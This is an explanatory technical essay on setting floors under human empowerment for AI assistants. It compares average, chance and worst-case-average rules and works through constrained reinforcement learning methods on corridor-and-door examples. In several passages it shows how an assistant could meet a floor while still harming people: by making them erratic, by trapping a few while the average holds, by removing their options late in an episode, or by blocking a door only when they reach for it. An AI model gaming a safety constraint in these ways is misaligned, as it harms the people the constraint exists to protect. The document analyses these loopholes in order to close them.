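# Average, probability and worst-case-average floors on human empowerment

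## Human empowerment, the floor and three ways to state it

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers devised it in the 2000s to give robots and simulated organisms a motive that did not depend on any particular task, and later applied it to people. An AI assistant that moves furniture, books meeting rooms or edits a shared file changes which futures a person can still choose to bring about, and empowerment measures this change. One proposed use of the measure is to set a floor, a level below which the assistant must not push the person's empowerment, whatever its task.

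A floor on human empowerment is easy to state when the assistant can predict the outcome of everything it does, but usually it can't. The same behavior may leave a person with plenty of options on nearly every occasion and almost none on a few. "Keep the person above one bit" then has at least three readings: the average must stay above one bit, drops below one bit must be rare, or the average over the worst occasions must not be too low. Which assistants are acceptable depends on the reading, and the differences are large enough to matter even in a very small example.

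### Counting options in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined the quantity as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". Think of a telephone line. Something goes in at one end, something comes out at the other, and the capacity of the line is the most that a listener can learn about the input from the output. For empowerment the input is what the agent does, the world is the line, and the output is the state in which the agent later finds itself. Write A for the action (or sequence of actions) and S′ for the later state. From a present state s,

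E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), with I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before the agent's action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is the uncertainty that the action accounts for. The maximum runs over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. It serves only to score the state, so the agent doesn't have to choose actions by the maximizing distribution.

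Suppose a person in a corridor can walk through one of eight doors, each leading to a different room. If they choose with equal odds, an onlooker has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about which room they will enter, and none after seeing which door they picked, so the person's empowerment is 3 bits. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), points out that in any world without randomness the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states within reach. Empowerment falls to 2 bits if four of the doors are locked, or to zero if all but one are locked. Each halving of the number of rooms removes one bit, so going from eight rooms to four loses as much empowerment as going from two to one. A door adds empowerment only if the person can use it to reach somewhere new. *AvE*, by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), sketches a robot that operates four doors, one too small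 for the person and another leading where a third already leads, so opening those two gains the person nothing.

Randomness can reduce empowerment without putting any room out of reach. Suppose the door mechanism sends the person to their chosen room half of the time and otherwise to one of the eight rooms at random. The chosen room then comes up with probability 0.5625 and each of the others with probability 0.0625. This leaves 2.22 bits of uncertainty after the choice, so empowerment falls to 0.78 bits, less than a reliable choice between two rooms would give. Empowerment therefore measures control rather than mere access. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, draw the same distinction between empowerment and older measures of side effects based on reachability, because a place can stay accessible to you even if only somebody else's actions ever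 take you there. Salge and colleagues describe an agent with zero empowerment as having no influence on the world that it can perceive, which they treat as equivalent to death from the point of view of the measure.

The assistant is part of the person's channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) builds that channel by averaging over what the assistant does in each state, so the same corridor can give the person 3 bits of empowerment with one assistant and none with another. A floor on the person's empowerment can therefore constrain the assistant. Empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. The paper counts bits over a window of several steps, and a person with eight distinguishable options at each of three steps has 9 bits over that window. A floor of one bit therefore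 needs to specify the window.

### What the person does, and what the person wants

Capacity describes the best use a person could make of their situation, whereas *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures the use they actually make of it. This measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information I between the person's current action and a randomly chosen future state, computed under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow, and summed over time with later steps counting for less. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. A hiker on a summit where many trails begin has high potential empowerment, the paper's name for capacity, and shows effective empowerment by setting off down different trails. Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity,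 because capacity is a maximum over behaviours.

In the corridor, a person who visits all eight rooms equally often has an effective empowerment of 3 bits. A person who splits their visits evenly between two rooms has 1 bit, and a person who always goes to the kitchen has zero, even though every door works.

Effective empowerment is practical because one can estimate it from how people behave, without guessing at what a more resourceful person could have done in their place. But it is awkward as the basis for a floor because, as in the kitchen case, a settled habit would register as a collapse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues go further and prove that, once the goal is given, a person who pursues it without any randomness generates no information of this kind. They call pursuing a goal and maximising such information opposite activities. An assistant bound by a floor on effective empowerment could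 in principle satisfy it by making the person more erratic, which would not protect them.

A different approach starts from goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a list of things a person might want and ask, for each goal g, how likely the person would be to attain it if they were pursuing it. They discount that probability for delay, call it the capability C(g), and combine the capabilities into

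I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

a form that they derive from a list of axioms, with ζ greater than 1. A person who can attain any one of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits, so eight rooms and eight matching goals again make 3 bits. The exponent rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, two certain goals are worth 1 bit and four goals at even odds are worth nothing. The faulty doors, at 0.5625 a room, come to 1.34 bits if one ignores the discount, against 0.78 for capacity.

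So far the two ways of counting differ only in degree, but they can also rank policies in opposite orders, as an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. Under the first policy, the assistant blocks every route to the goals but leaves the person a board of seven switches, of which they can flip one or none at each step. That gives eight options per step, 512 distinguishable histories, and 9 bits of capacity. Under the second policy, the switches are dead, but the person can go to any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never go, which gives thirteen histories and about 3.70 bits. Capacity is much higher under the first policy, even though the person can attain none of the goals under it and can attain whichever one they hold under the second.

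Rewiring does similar damage. If each of the eight doors secretly opens onto some other door's room, the capacity is still 3 bits, because the choice of door still determines the room, but a person who trusts the labels never reaches the room they want. In a two-goal version, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues swap the outcomes of an interface that works 90 per cent of the time. An onlooker can still infer 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person goes from nearly always succeeding to never succeeding.

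Because these examples could have been chosen to make the measure fail, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drew 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal and no label was wrong. They ranked the states by capacity and by a score that rises with goal-based power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean full agreement, so the two rankings are related, but only loosely. The goal-based measure depends on who writes the list of goals and on how good the model of the person's behaviour is. But a floor in bits of capacity protects a person's influence over their surroundings and does not guarantee that they can get what they want.

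### Why a floor and not a target

Most work on human empowerment tries to increase it. Du and colleagues set the assistant's reward to the ordinary task reward plus a coefficient times the person's estimated empowerment. In all but small worlds, the estimate is a proxy that takes less computation, such as the spread of final states. In one of their experiments, a simulated person stood at the centre of a grid, hemmed in by four blocks that a robot could move. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal from a short list containing the right answer always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success dropped to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate goal, and to 55 per cent when the short list left out the true goal, usually because the robot had put a block on the square the person wanted. The robot that raised the person's empowerment succeeded in every trial,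 but the person took 4.8 steps.

The grid is small and the person is simulated, so the exact figures don't generalize. Still, the results suggest that helping with a known task is faster, while preserving options protects the person when the assistant has got the task wrong. A floor is meant to combine these benefits by letting the assistant pursue the task but ruling out some of the actions it could take along the way.

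There are also reasons to distrust maximisation itself. In the switchboard example, an assistant that maximises capacity always picks the board, because it gives 9 bits rather than 3.70. If the assistant instead pursues some useful task subject to a floor of 3 bits, both policies are admissible, and it can choose the one that opens the goals if that serves the task better. A floor of 5 bits would admit only the switchboard, so a floor set too high becomes a target again. Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot maximising capacity would give people as many options as possible, even an overwhelming number, and would have no reason to ask for confirmation before carrying out an order that might be a mistake. Increasing one person's power can also reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise one user's effective empowerment and found that a bystander lost some in 27 to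 96 per cent of randomly generated environments, depending on the set-up.

A weighted bonus like the one Du and colleagues use also lets task reward make up for lost empowerment. If one bit of empowerment is worth one unit of reward, a task that yields four units justifies taking all 3 bits away from the person in the corridor. With a floor, no amount of task reward makes up for empowerment falling below the minimum.

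The drawback of a floor is that it gives the assistant no reason to preserve empowerment above it. If taking a person from 3 bits down to 1 makes the task slightly quicker, a floor of 1 bit gives no reason against it. A designer can address this by adding a small bonus for empowerment above the floor. It is harder to ensure that the floor can be met at all. If a storm may block the corridor whatever the assistant does, no behaviour keeps the person above 1 bit with certainty. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that their long-term measure of power could constrain some other objective, for instance by forbidding it to fall below its starting value, but they note that the resulting problem might have no solution. They study soft maximisation instead. No published experiment seems to have enforced any version of a floor on human empowerment, so results about safety limits come from other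 quantities, such as energy use, and can be extended to empowerment only by argument.

### Policies, episodes and constraints

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, usually models the assistant's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the assistant takes an action, and chance picks the next state with odds that depend on the two. The assistant's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The standard aim, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, write it, is the policy with the highest expected return,

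E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E without a state behind it means an average over everything that chance might do. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of a reward now.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs alongside the reward, each with a threshold. The assistant looks for the best policy among those whose expected costs stay within their thresholds. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, applies a CMDP to limit the energy a robot uses. It separates limits on a discounted sum, which suit cumulative quantities, from limits on the mean value per step. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) has the same structure for episodes with a fixed number of steps, with thresholds on the expected total cost over the episode. Treating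 lost bits of empowerment as the cost turns the upper limit into a floor on empowerment. Yang and colleagues already compute the expected discounted sum of a person's effective empowerment over an episode, both to train the assistant and to measure the harm to bystanders, but they don't put a limit on it.

An expected discounted sum averages over the moments of an episode and over the episodes that chance might produce. Either average can stay high even when a person's empowerment collapses. Suppose that in a very long episode with γ = 0.95, a person has 3 bits of empowerment at every moment except one, fifty steps in, when they have none. Their weighted average is still 2.99 bits. To separate the two kinds of averaging, let X be the person's lowest empowerment at any point in an episode, which is zero in this example. This is a severe way to score an episode, and one can argue that a brief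 lapse should count for less, but it has the advantage of leaving only the question of what to require of X when X varies from one episode to the next.

### Three demands on the same number

The average rule, or expectation floor, is

E[X] ≥ c.

The chance rule, or chance constraint, limits the probability of a breach, that is, of an episode in which X falls below the floor b:

P(X < b) ≤ α.

The third rule uses conditional value-at-risk, CVaR for short, a quantity better known from finance. It is the mean of X over the worst α share of episodes, and the rule requires

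CVaR_α(X) ≥ d, where CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

and q(u) is the u-quantile of X, the value that marks off the worst share u of episodes from the rest. Higher is better here. In finance and engineering people often apply CVaR to losses, and then the signs turn round.

The three rules can be compared on a list of 10,000 episodes, ordered from worst to best, with α set to 1 per cent. The average rule takes the mean of the whole list. The chance rule permits at most 100 episodes below b, so the 101st entry must be at least b. That entry is the value-at-risk, so a chance constraint is the same as a limit on value-at-risk. The CVaR rule takes the mean of the first 100 entries. When α is 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it becomes the worst case.

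None of this depends on which kind of empowerment X records. Capacity, effective empowerment and goal-based power would all do.

### Four assistants

Four assistants carry out the same task for the person in the corridor, and the person's empowerment stays constant within each episode. Assistant A leaves the person a choice of all eight rooms, or 3 bits, in 98 per cent of episodes and no choice in the other 2 per cent. B always leaves 2.4 bits, equivalent to a choice of between five and six rooms. C is like A but leaves no choice in only 0.8 per cent of episodes. D leaves 3 bits in 97 per cent of episodes and 0.9 bits in the other 3 per cent, which is about the empowerment two doors provide if they misfire once in eighty tries.

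| Assistant | Lowest empowerment, X | Mean of X (bits) | Chance that X is below 1 bit | Mean of X over the worst 1% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits in 98%, 0 in 2% | 2.94 | 2% | 0 |
| B | 2.4 bits always | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 bits in 99.2%, 0 in 0.8% | 2.976 | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| D | 3 bits in 97%, 0.9 in 3% | 2.937 | 3% | 0.9 |

The last column gives the mean over the worst 100 of 10,000 episodes. For A, all 100 are collapses, so the mean is zero. C has only 80 collapses, so its worst 100 also include 20 ordinary episodes at 3 bits, and the mean is 60/100 = 0.6 bits. For D, all 100 are at 0.9 bits, so the mean is also 0.9.

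For example, the limits could be an average of at least 2.5 bits, a chance of at most 1 per cent of falling below 1 bit, and an average of at least 0.8 bits over the worst 1 per cent of cases.

B is the only one of the four assistants that fails the average rule, and also the only one that never takes the person below 1 bit. With a threshold of 2.5 bits, an assistant that leaves the person with either 3 bits or none can remove all of the person's options in one episode out of six before its average falls below the threshold. One may still want the average rule, because B does take something real from the person in every episode, but the rule offers little protection against rare disasters and is the wrong one to adopt for that purpose.

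A and D fail the chance rule, while A and C fail the CVaR rule, so the two tail rules disagree only about C and D. C leaves the person with no options in 80 of 10,000 episodes, and D leaves them slightly below the floor in 300. The chance rule counts breaches regardless of depth, so D fails for breaching more often and C passes. Depth matters under the CVaR rule, so D does better, with 0.9 bits across the whole tail against C's zero bits in four-fifths of it. The right verdict depends on whether a person left with no options can recover. C looks tolerable if they can start afresh in the next episode, but D is plainly safer if they cannot.

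C's CVaR figure oddly depends on its good episodes, because they make up a fifth of its tail. If C offered 64 rooms on ordinary days, or 6 bits instead of 3, its worst-1-per-cent average would double to 1.2 bits, enough to pass, with exactly as many collapses as before. This can only happen when breaches are rarer than α, and a designer can limit it by giving no credit for bits above a cap.

### When CVaR guarantees the chance rule

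D passes the CVaR rule but fails the chance rule because the CVaR limit is 0.8 bits, the chance rule's floor is 1 bit, and D's bad episodes are between the two. If the CVaR limit is raised to 1 bit, D, at 0.9 bits, fails the CVaR rule too, and B is the only one of the four that still passes.

At this setting any policy that passes the CVaR rule must also pass the chance rule, and this is true in general, not just for these four. Suppose the first 100 in the list of 10,000 episodes have a mean of at least 1 bit. The best of them must then be at least 1 bit, because a mean cannot exceed its largest member, and every later episode is at least as good. At most 99 episodes therefore fall below 1 bit, so the policy passes the chance rule. More generally, if the probability of falling below b were greater than α, the worst α share would consist entirely of outcomes below b. Its mean would then be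 below b too, and the policy would fail the CVaR rule.

Both settings, the level in bits and the percentage of episodes, have to match. A CVaR limit of 1 bit on the worst 5 per cent of episodes guarantees only that empowerment falls below 1 bit in at most 5 per cent of all episodes. A CVaR limit lower than the floor doesn't restrict how often the floor is breached. For example, an assistant that held the person at 0.9 bits in every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.8 bits but breach a 1-bit floor every time.

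Passing the chance rule doesn't guarantee passing the CVaR rule. C breaches the floor in 0.8 per cent of episodes, which is within the 1 per cent allowance, but its worst-1-per-cent average is 0.6 bits, well below the required 1. In optimisation, the CVaR rule is called a safe approximation of the chance rule because every policy it accepts also satisfies the chance rule, though it rejects some that the chance rule would accept. It rejects more of them when breaches are deeper. Suppose ordinary episodes are worth 3 bits. If every breach is a fall to 0.9 bits, a policy can pass the CVaR rule with breaches in up to 0.95 per cent of episodes, close to the 1 per cent that the chance rule allows. If every breach is a fall to zero, the limit is 0.67 per cent. An assistant that leaves the person with zero bits in 0.9 per cent of episodes therefore passes the chance rule but fails the CVaR rule,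 with a worst-1-per-cent average of 0.3 bits.

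## The case for a floor on the discounted average

The average rule accepts assistant A, which leaves the person with no options in one episode out of fifty, but it can also exclude assistants that the tail rules accept. An assistant that held the person at 1.1 bits in every episode would satisfy a chance rule or a CVaR rule set at 1 bit, but would fail an average rule set at, say, 2.5 bits. If assistants do harm mostly by reducing people's options slightly in every episode, the average is the right thing to limit. Designers also know more about enforcing a limit on the average than about enforcing the other limits.

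Enforcing it requires a different way of scoring an episode. The comparison of the four assistants used X, the person's lowest empowerment at any point. The discounted average is

Y = (1 − γ)(e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …),

where e₀, e₁ and so on are the person's empowerment at successive steps, and the floor is E[Y] ≥ c. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so Y is in bits. Y is a sum with one term per step. A minimum is not, so the results below hold for Y and don't carry over to X.

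### Why the problem is linear

Take any policy and ask what share of its time the assistant spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. These shares make up the policy's occupancy measure:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and e(s, a) is the person's empowerment at that moment, the average reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and the average empowerment is Σ x(s, a) e(s, a). Choosing a policy then comes down to choosing the shares:

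maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) e(s, a) ≥ c,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here ρ(s) is the chance of starting in s. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states. Everything is linear in x, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the same programme with ceilings on costs in place of the floor. They point out that it needs a known model of the world and a moderate number of states.

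The solution defines a policy in which the assistant takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. This policy depends only on the current state, but the assistant loses nothing by ignoring the history. Any policy, including one that uses memory, has an occupancy measure, and the same formula turns that measure into a memoryless policy with the same average reward and average empowerment. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the result for finite problems to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, and *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes it for countably many states and actions.

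Suppose the assistant is moving furniture through the corridor with eight doors. At each step it can stack furniture in the corridor, which earns 10 units of reward but blocks every door for that step, or carry it round the outside, which earns 4 units and leaves the person all 3 bits. A floor of 2.5 bits allows stacking for up to one-sixth of the discounted time. The best memoryless policy stacks with probability one-sixth at each step, for an average reward of 5. A deterministic memoryless policy would either always stack and miss the floor, or never stack and earn 4. Kushwaha and colleagues mention this kind of randomising in connection with several constraints, but a single constraint can make it necessary. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, some optimal policy under M constraints uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would, so with a single floor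 the assistant needs to randomise in at most one state.

### Finding the price of a bit

An assistant that has to learn from experience doesn't have the table of probabilities that a linear programme needs. It can instead be trained on r + λe, with no floor, so that each bit of empowerment is worth λ units of reward. In the corridor, stacking earns 10 and carrying earns 4 + 3λ. The assistant therefore always stacks if λ is below 2, never stacks if λ is above 2, and has no preference if λ is exactly 2.

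The Lagrangian connects the price to the floor:

L(π, λ) = average reward + λ(E[Y] − c).

For any price, the largest value of L over all policies is at least the best reward possible under the floor, because the best permitted policy already scores at least that much. In the corridor this upper bound is 7.5 at λ = 1, 5.5 at λ = 3, and exactly 5, the true optimum, at λ = 2. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the lowest upper bound always equals the optimum, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the floor. Their proof uses the fact that a blend of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, which makes the best reward a concave function of the floor. A straight line can touch a concave curve at any point without crossing it, and the steepness of that line is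 the price at which the upper bound equals the optimum. In the corridor the curve is the straight line 10 − 2c, so raising the floor by one bit lowers the best reward by 2. Altman obtained a similar result for problems with countably many states, under suitable conditions.

To find the price, Paternain and colleagues repeat three steps. They train a policy on r + λe with any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, measure the average it achieves, and then update

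λ ← max(0, λ − η(E[Y] − c)),

where η is a step size. A shortfall raises the price and a surplus lowers it. Starting from λ = 0 in the corridor with η = 0.6, the assistant stacks all the time, falls 2.5 bits short, and the price rises to 1.5. It stacks again, and the price rises to 3. Now it carries everything round the outside, and the price drifts down through 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1 to 1.8, where stacking pays again and the price jumps to 3.3. From then on the assistant stacks in every sixth round.

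*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* says the zero-gap result makes a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers.

That 2021 paper is right about the multiplier λ, but the right λ doesn't by itself determine the right policy. In the corridor run, the average over six rounds meets the floor exactly, while the policy in any single round either always stacks or never does. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) makes the final policy converge by subtracting a small penalty on λ² from the Lagrangian. The penalty introduces a bias, and the proof assumes, roughly, that any policy that small changes can't improve is close to the best.

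A floor on the average is therefore a weighted bonus whose weight adjusts. If the reward for stacking rose from 10 to 100, the assistant would block the doors permanently under a fixed weight of 2. Under the floor, the weight would rise to 32, and the assistant would still stack only one-sixth of the time.

With neural networks a gap remains, but Paternain and colleagues show that it is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They concede that most networks in use can't imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. In their test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal over one of two bridges, with a limit of 1 per cent on crossing the shorter, unsafe one (each crossing counts as 1 towards the limit). The agent learned to take the safe bridge, but it learned no successful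 policy when given a very coarse description of the grid.

### Keeping to the floor during training

In the first round of the corridor run, the assistant constantly blocks every door. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it does if the assistant is learning in somebody's home. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents the method for ceilings on cost. With a floor on empowerment, one update goes as follows.

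1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and estimate its average reward and average empowerment.
2. Estimate how much each action raises or lowers later reward and later empowerment compared with the policy's usual behaviour.
3. Find the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, among those whose estimated empowerment stays above the floor and whose action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ. The set of policies within δ is the trust region.
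4. If the proposed policy fails the estimated floor after all, shorten the step until it passes.
5. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the floor, ignore the reward for this update and only raise empowerment.

The estimates in step 2 use only the old policy's episodes. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, they have the right value and gradient at the old policy, so they are accurate for small changes and get worse for large ones. Achiam and colleagues show that, after an update, the discounted sum can miss its limit by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε here is the largest expected change, in any state, that the new choice of action makes to the later sum. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400ε, while 3 bits at every step add up to a discounted sum of only 300. The bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1 per cent of that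 total only if ε is no more than about 0.002 bits.

The better evidence is experimental. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle wider than the permitted area. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and held it there. The adjustable-penalty method usually ended within the limit but overshot and undershot on the way. Starting it with a very high penalty kept it safe but substantially reduced its reward. Fixed penalties did worse. For the four-legged robot on the circle, a penalty of 1 led to huge violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. None of these costs was a loss of empowerment, so the results apply to empowerment only if it behaves like an ordinary cost.

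### Good episodes pay for collapses

The first objection to an average floor is that good episodes make up for collapses, as assistant A illustrates. A better algorithm wouldn't fix this. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes CPO and two of its rivals as different updates that enforce the same mean-cost objective, which can improve the tail indirectly but doesn't specify it.

The linearity that makes the problem easy also causes the trouble. Suppose one assistant throws its die at every step, and another throws it only at the start of an episode and stacks furniture until the end if it rolls a six. The first interrupts everybody briefly and often, while the second leaves one person in six with no way out of the corridor for the whole episode. Both have the same occupancy measure, average reward and average empowerment, so no limit on the discounted average can separate them. A designer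 could insist on the memoryless policy, which throws the die at every step and so spreads the loss, but this works here because the doors open again at the next step. If stacking jammed them for good, throwing a die at every step would only randomise when the person gets trapped.

### Late losses hardly count

The second objection is that a floor on the discounted average allows a person's empowerment to collapse late in an episode. The discounted weights from step T onwards add up to γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a permanent collapse from step 300 therefore removes only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, of the discounted total. A person who had 3 bits until then still has an average of 2.85. The assistant could give everyone 3 bits for 179 steps and nothing afterwards, in every episode, and still satisfy a floor of 2.5.

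If γ is raised to 0.999, the collapse at step 300 reduces the total by 74 per cent. The assistant can then take everything only after step 1,791, and the CPO bound becomes about a hundred times looser for the same δ and ε. A designer could instead drop discounting and put the floor on the long-run mean per step, which gives late losses their full weight. But a long-run mean is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch at the beginning, even one as long as a person's life. For episodes of known length, weighting all steps equally avoids both problems, though good episodes can still make up for bad ones.

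### How far a high average limits collapse

Defenders of the average can reply that if empowerment has a maximum, good episodes can only make up for so much. Suppose a score X never exceeds M, its average is at least c, and b is a floor below M. Let p = P(X < b). Breaches contribute less than b each and all other episodes at most M, so

c ≤ E[X] ≤ pb + (1 − p)M,

and therefore p ≤ (M − c)/(M − b).

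With M = 3 and b = 1, an average of 2.5 bits guarantees that at most 25 per cent of episodes fall below 1 bit. To guarantee at most 1 per cent, the average must be at least 2.98 bits. No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because an assistant that leaves the human with just under 1 bit in some episodes and 3 bits in all others can come arbitrarily close to this one.

A floor of 2.98 protects people, but it also rejects assistant C, whose average is 2.976 and which breaches the 1-bit floor in only 0.8 per cent of episodes. It would also reject an assistant that kept everyone at a steady 2.97 bits and never came near a collapse. In the furniture example, the floor cuts the average reward from 5 to 4.04, barely more than the 4 the assistant would earn by avoiding the corridor and carrying everything round the outside.

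The guarantee also depends on the cap, M. If some episodes offer 64 rooms, M is 6 bits, and an average of 2.5 bits guarantees only that at most 70 per cent of episodes fall below 1 bit. The guarantee also covers only the score being averaged. A floor on E[Y] limits how many episodes have a low discounted average, but an episode in which the person loses everything at step 300 doesn't have a low discounted average, so it isn't among those the floor limits.

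### When the cost depends on the assistant

So far we have assumed that e(s, a) doesn't depend on the policy. That is true of the energy a robot uses, but often not of a person's empowerment, because the assistant is part of the person's channel. Effective empowerment and the goal-based measure of Heitzig and Potham both depend on what the assistant will do later. If the assistant changes what it would do in the kitchen, the person's empowerment in the corridor can change even though nothing in the corridor has. Then e(s, a) depends on the policy, and the programme is no longer linear.

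Consider a person with two buttons and two rooms. One assistant takes them to the left room when they press left and to the right room when they press right. Another does the opposite. Each gives the person 1 bit of capacity, because the button determines the room. An assistant that secretly tosses a coin between the two behaviours at every press leaves them with zero, because the button no longer affects where they end up. A linear calculation would average the two capacities and give 1 bit. When looking a single step ahead, this calculation can overestimate capacity but never underestimate it. Mutual information is convex in the channel, so an assistant that randomises between two behaviours never leaves the person with more than the average of the two capacities, and may leave much less. This is a problem for the method because its best policies often involve randomising. The linear calculation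 is correct in the furniture example only because a person who finds the doors blocked stays in the corridor, where the failure is visible, so their capacity really is five-sixths of 3 bits.

The learning methods still run, but without their guarantees. An assistant trained on r + λe is optimising a reward that changes with its own behaviour. Heitzig and Potham identify this as a case of performative reinforcement learning, in which policies alter their own rewards. The CPO bound accounts for changes in which states the assistant visits, but would need an extra term for changes in e. A small trust region should keep that term small, but would slow learning.

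The linear programme applies again if the measure holds the assistant's behaviour fixed, for instance by calculating the person's empowerment as though the assistant did nothing. But then an assistant that holds a door shut only when the person reaches for the handle scores 3 bits forever. Fixing the behaviour to the policy from the previous round of training isn't obviously better. If that policy left the doors alone, the corridor scores 3 bits whatever the new policy does, so the new policy can hold them shut. If it does, the corridor scores zero in the next round whatever the assistant does, and no policy meets the floor. Letting the score depend on the assistant's present action, and fixing only its later ones, solves this case because holding a door shut then lowers the score at once. It doesn't solve the case of the two buttons, where each behaviour scores 1 bit on its own but the coin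 toss still leaves the person with none.

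## The case for limiting how often control collapses

A chance constraint can require that human empowerment fall below 1 bit in at most 1 per cent of episodes, without restricting anything else. Assistant C meets this constraint but would fail an average floor strict enough to guarantee the same limit.

The rule works best where failure is clearly defined, such as when a person can't leave a room or stop a machine. Most people can understand "at most one episode in a hundred" and argue about whether one is too many. An inspector with the logs of 10,000 episodes can check the limit by counting lock-ins, without estimating anybody's capacity in bits. The inspector also doesn't have to choose between capacity and goal-based power, because a person who can do nothing scores at or near the bottom of both scales. Extra options in other episodes don't offset a collapse, so C's 80 collapses in 10,000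 episodes all count, however many rooms it offers on ordinary days.

The name comes from Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming*, published in *Management Science* in 1959. They allowed a plan to break a constraint with at most a stated probability. Water engineers, and later roboticists, applied the idea to step-by-step decisions. *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (2019) describes how Undurti and How gave a robot a penalty of one unit for violating a hard constraint, and how Santana, Thiébaux and Williams then bounded the probability of a violation while the robot carries out its policy. In *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024), Oguri lets the user set the required probability of safety, such as 99.9 per cent, and plans the spacecraft's path to meet it.

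### A record of past breaches

The probability of a breach isn't a sum with one term per step, so the linear programme for the discounted average doesn't apply to it as it stands. A small addition to the state makes it apply. Let z be 0 at the start of an episode and switch to 1, for good, the first time the person's empowerment falls below the floor. If the episode has N steps, then

E[z_N] = P(X < b),

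because the average of a number that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Charge the assistant a cost of z_N at the end of the episode, limit the expected cost to α, and the chance constraint has become an ordinary CMDP on an augmented state. The number of states only doubles.

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) also enlarges the state to handle a limit on a whole mission. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues use the yes/no record with its values reversed, so that 1 means the run is still safe. Their method sets a penalty λ for a breach and finds the best policy for that penalty by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. A higher penalty never produces more breaches, so they can find the right one by repeatedly halving the search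 range. At that penalty two deterministic policies may tie, one within the limit and one over it. If one breaches in 0.4 per cent of episodes, the other in 2.4 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent, the assistant chooses between them at random before each episode, using the riskier policy 30 per cent of the time. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) builds the same record into a linear programme.

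Without the record, the best policy depends on history. Suppose that at noon the person is in the corridor with every door open. In one episode the doors have worked all morning, and in another they jammed at nine and came free at ten. The state at noon is the same in both, but the second episode already counts as a breach, and blocking the doors again doesn't add another. An assistant that sees only the present state can't follow the most rewarding policy, which protects the doors in the first episode and blocks them freely in the second.

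Randomising addresses a different problem. Each deterministic policy has a fixed breach probability, such as the 0.4 and 2.4 per cent above. An assistant that cannot randomise between the two has to choose the safer one and leave most of its breach allowance unused.

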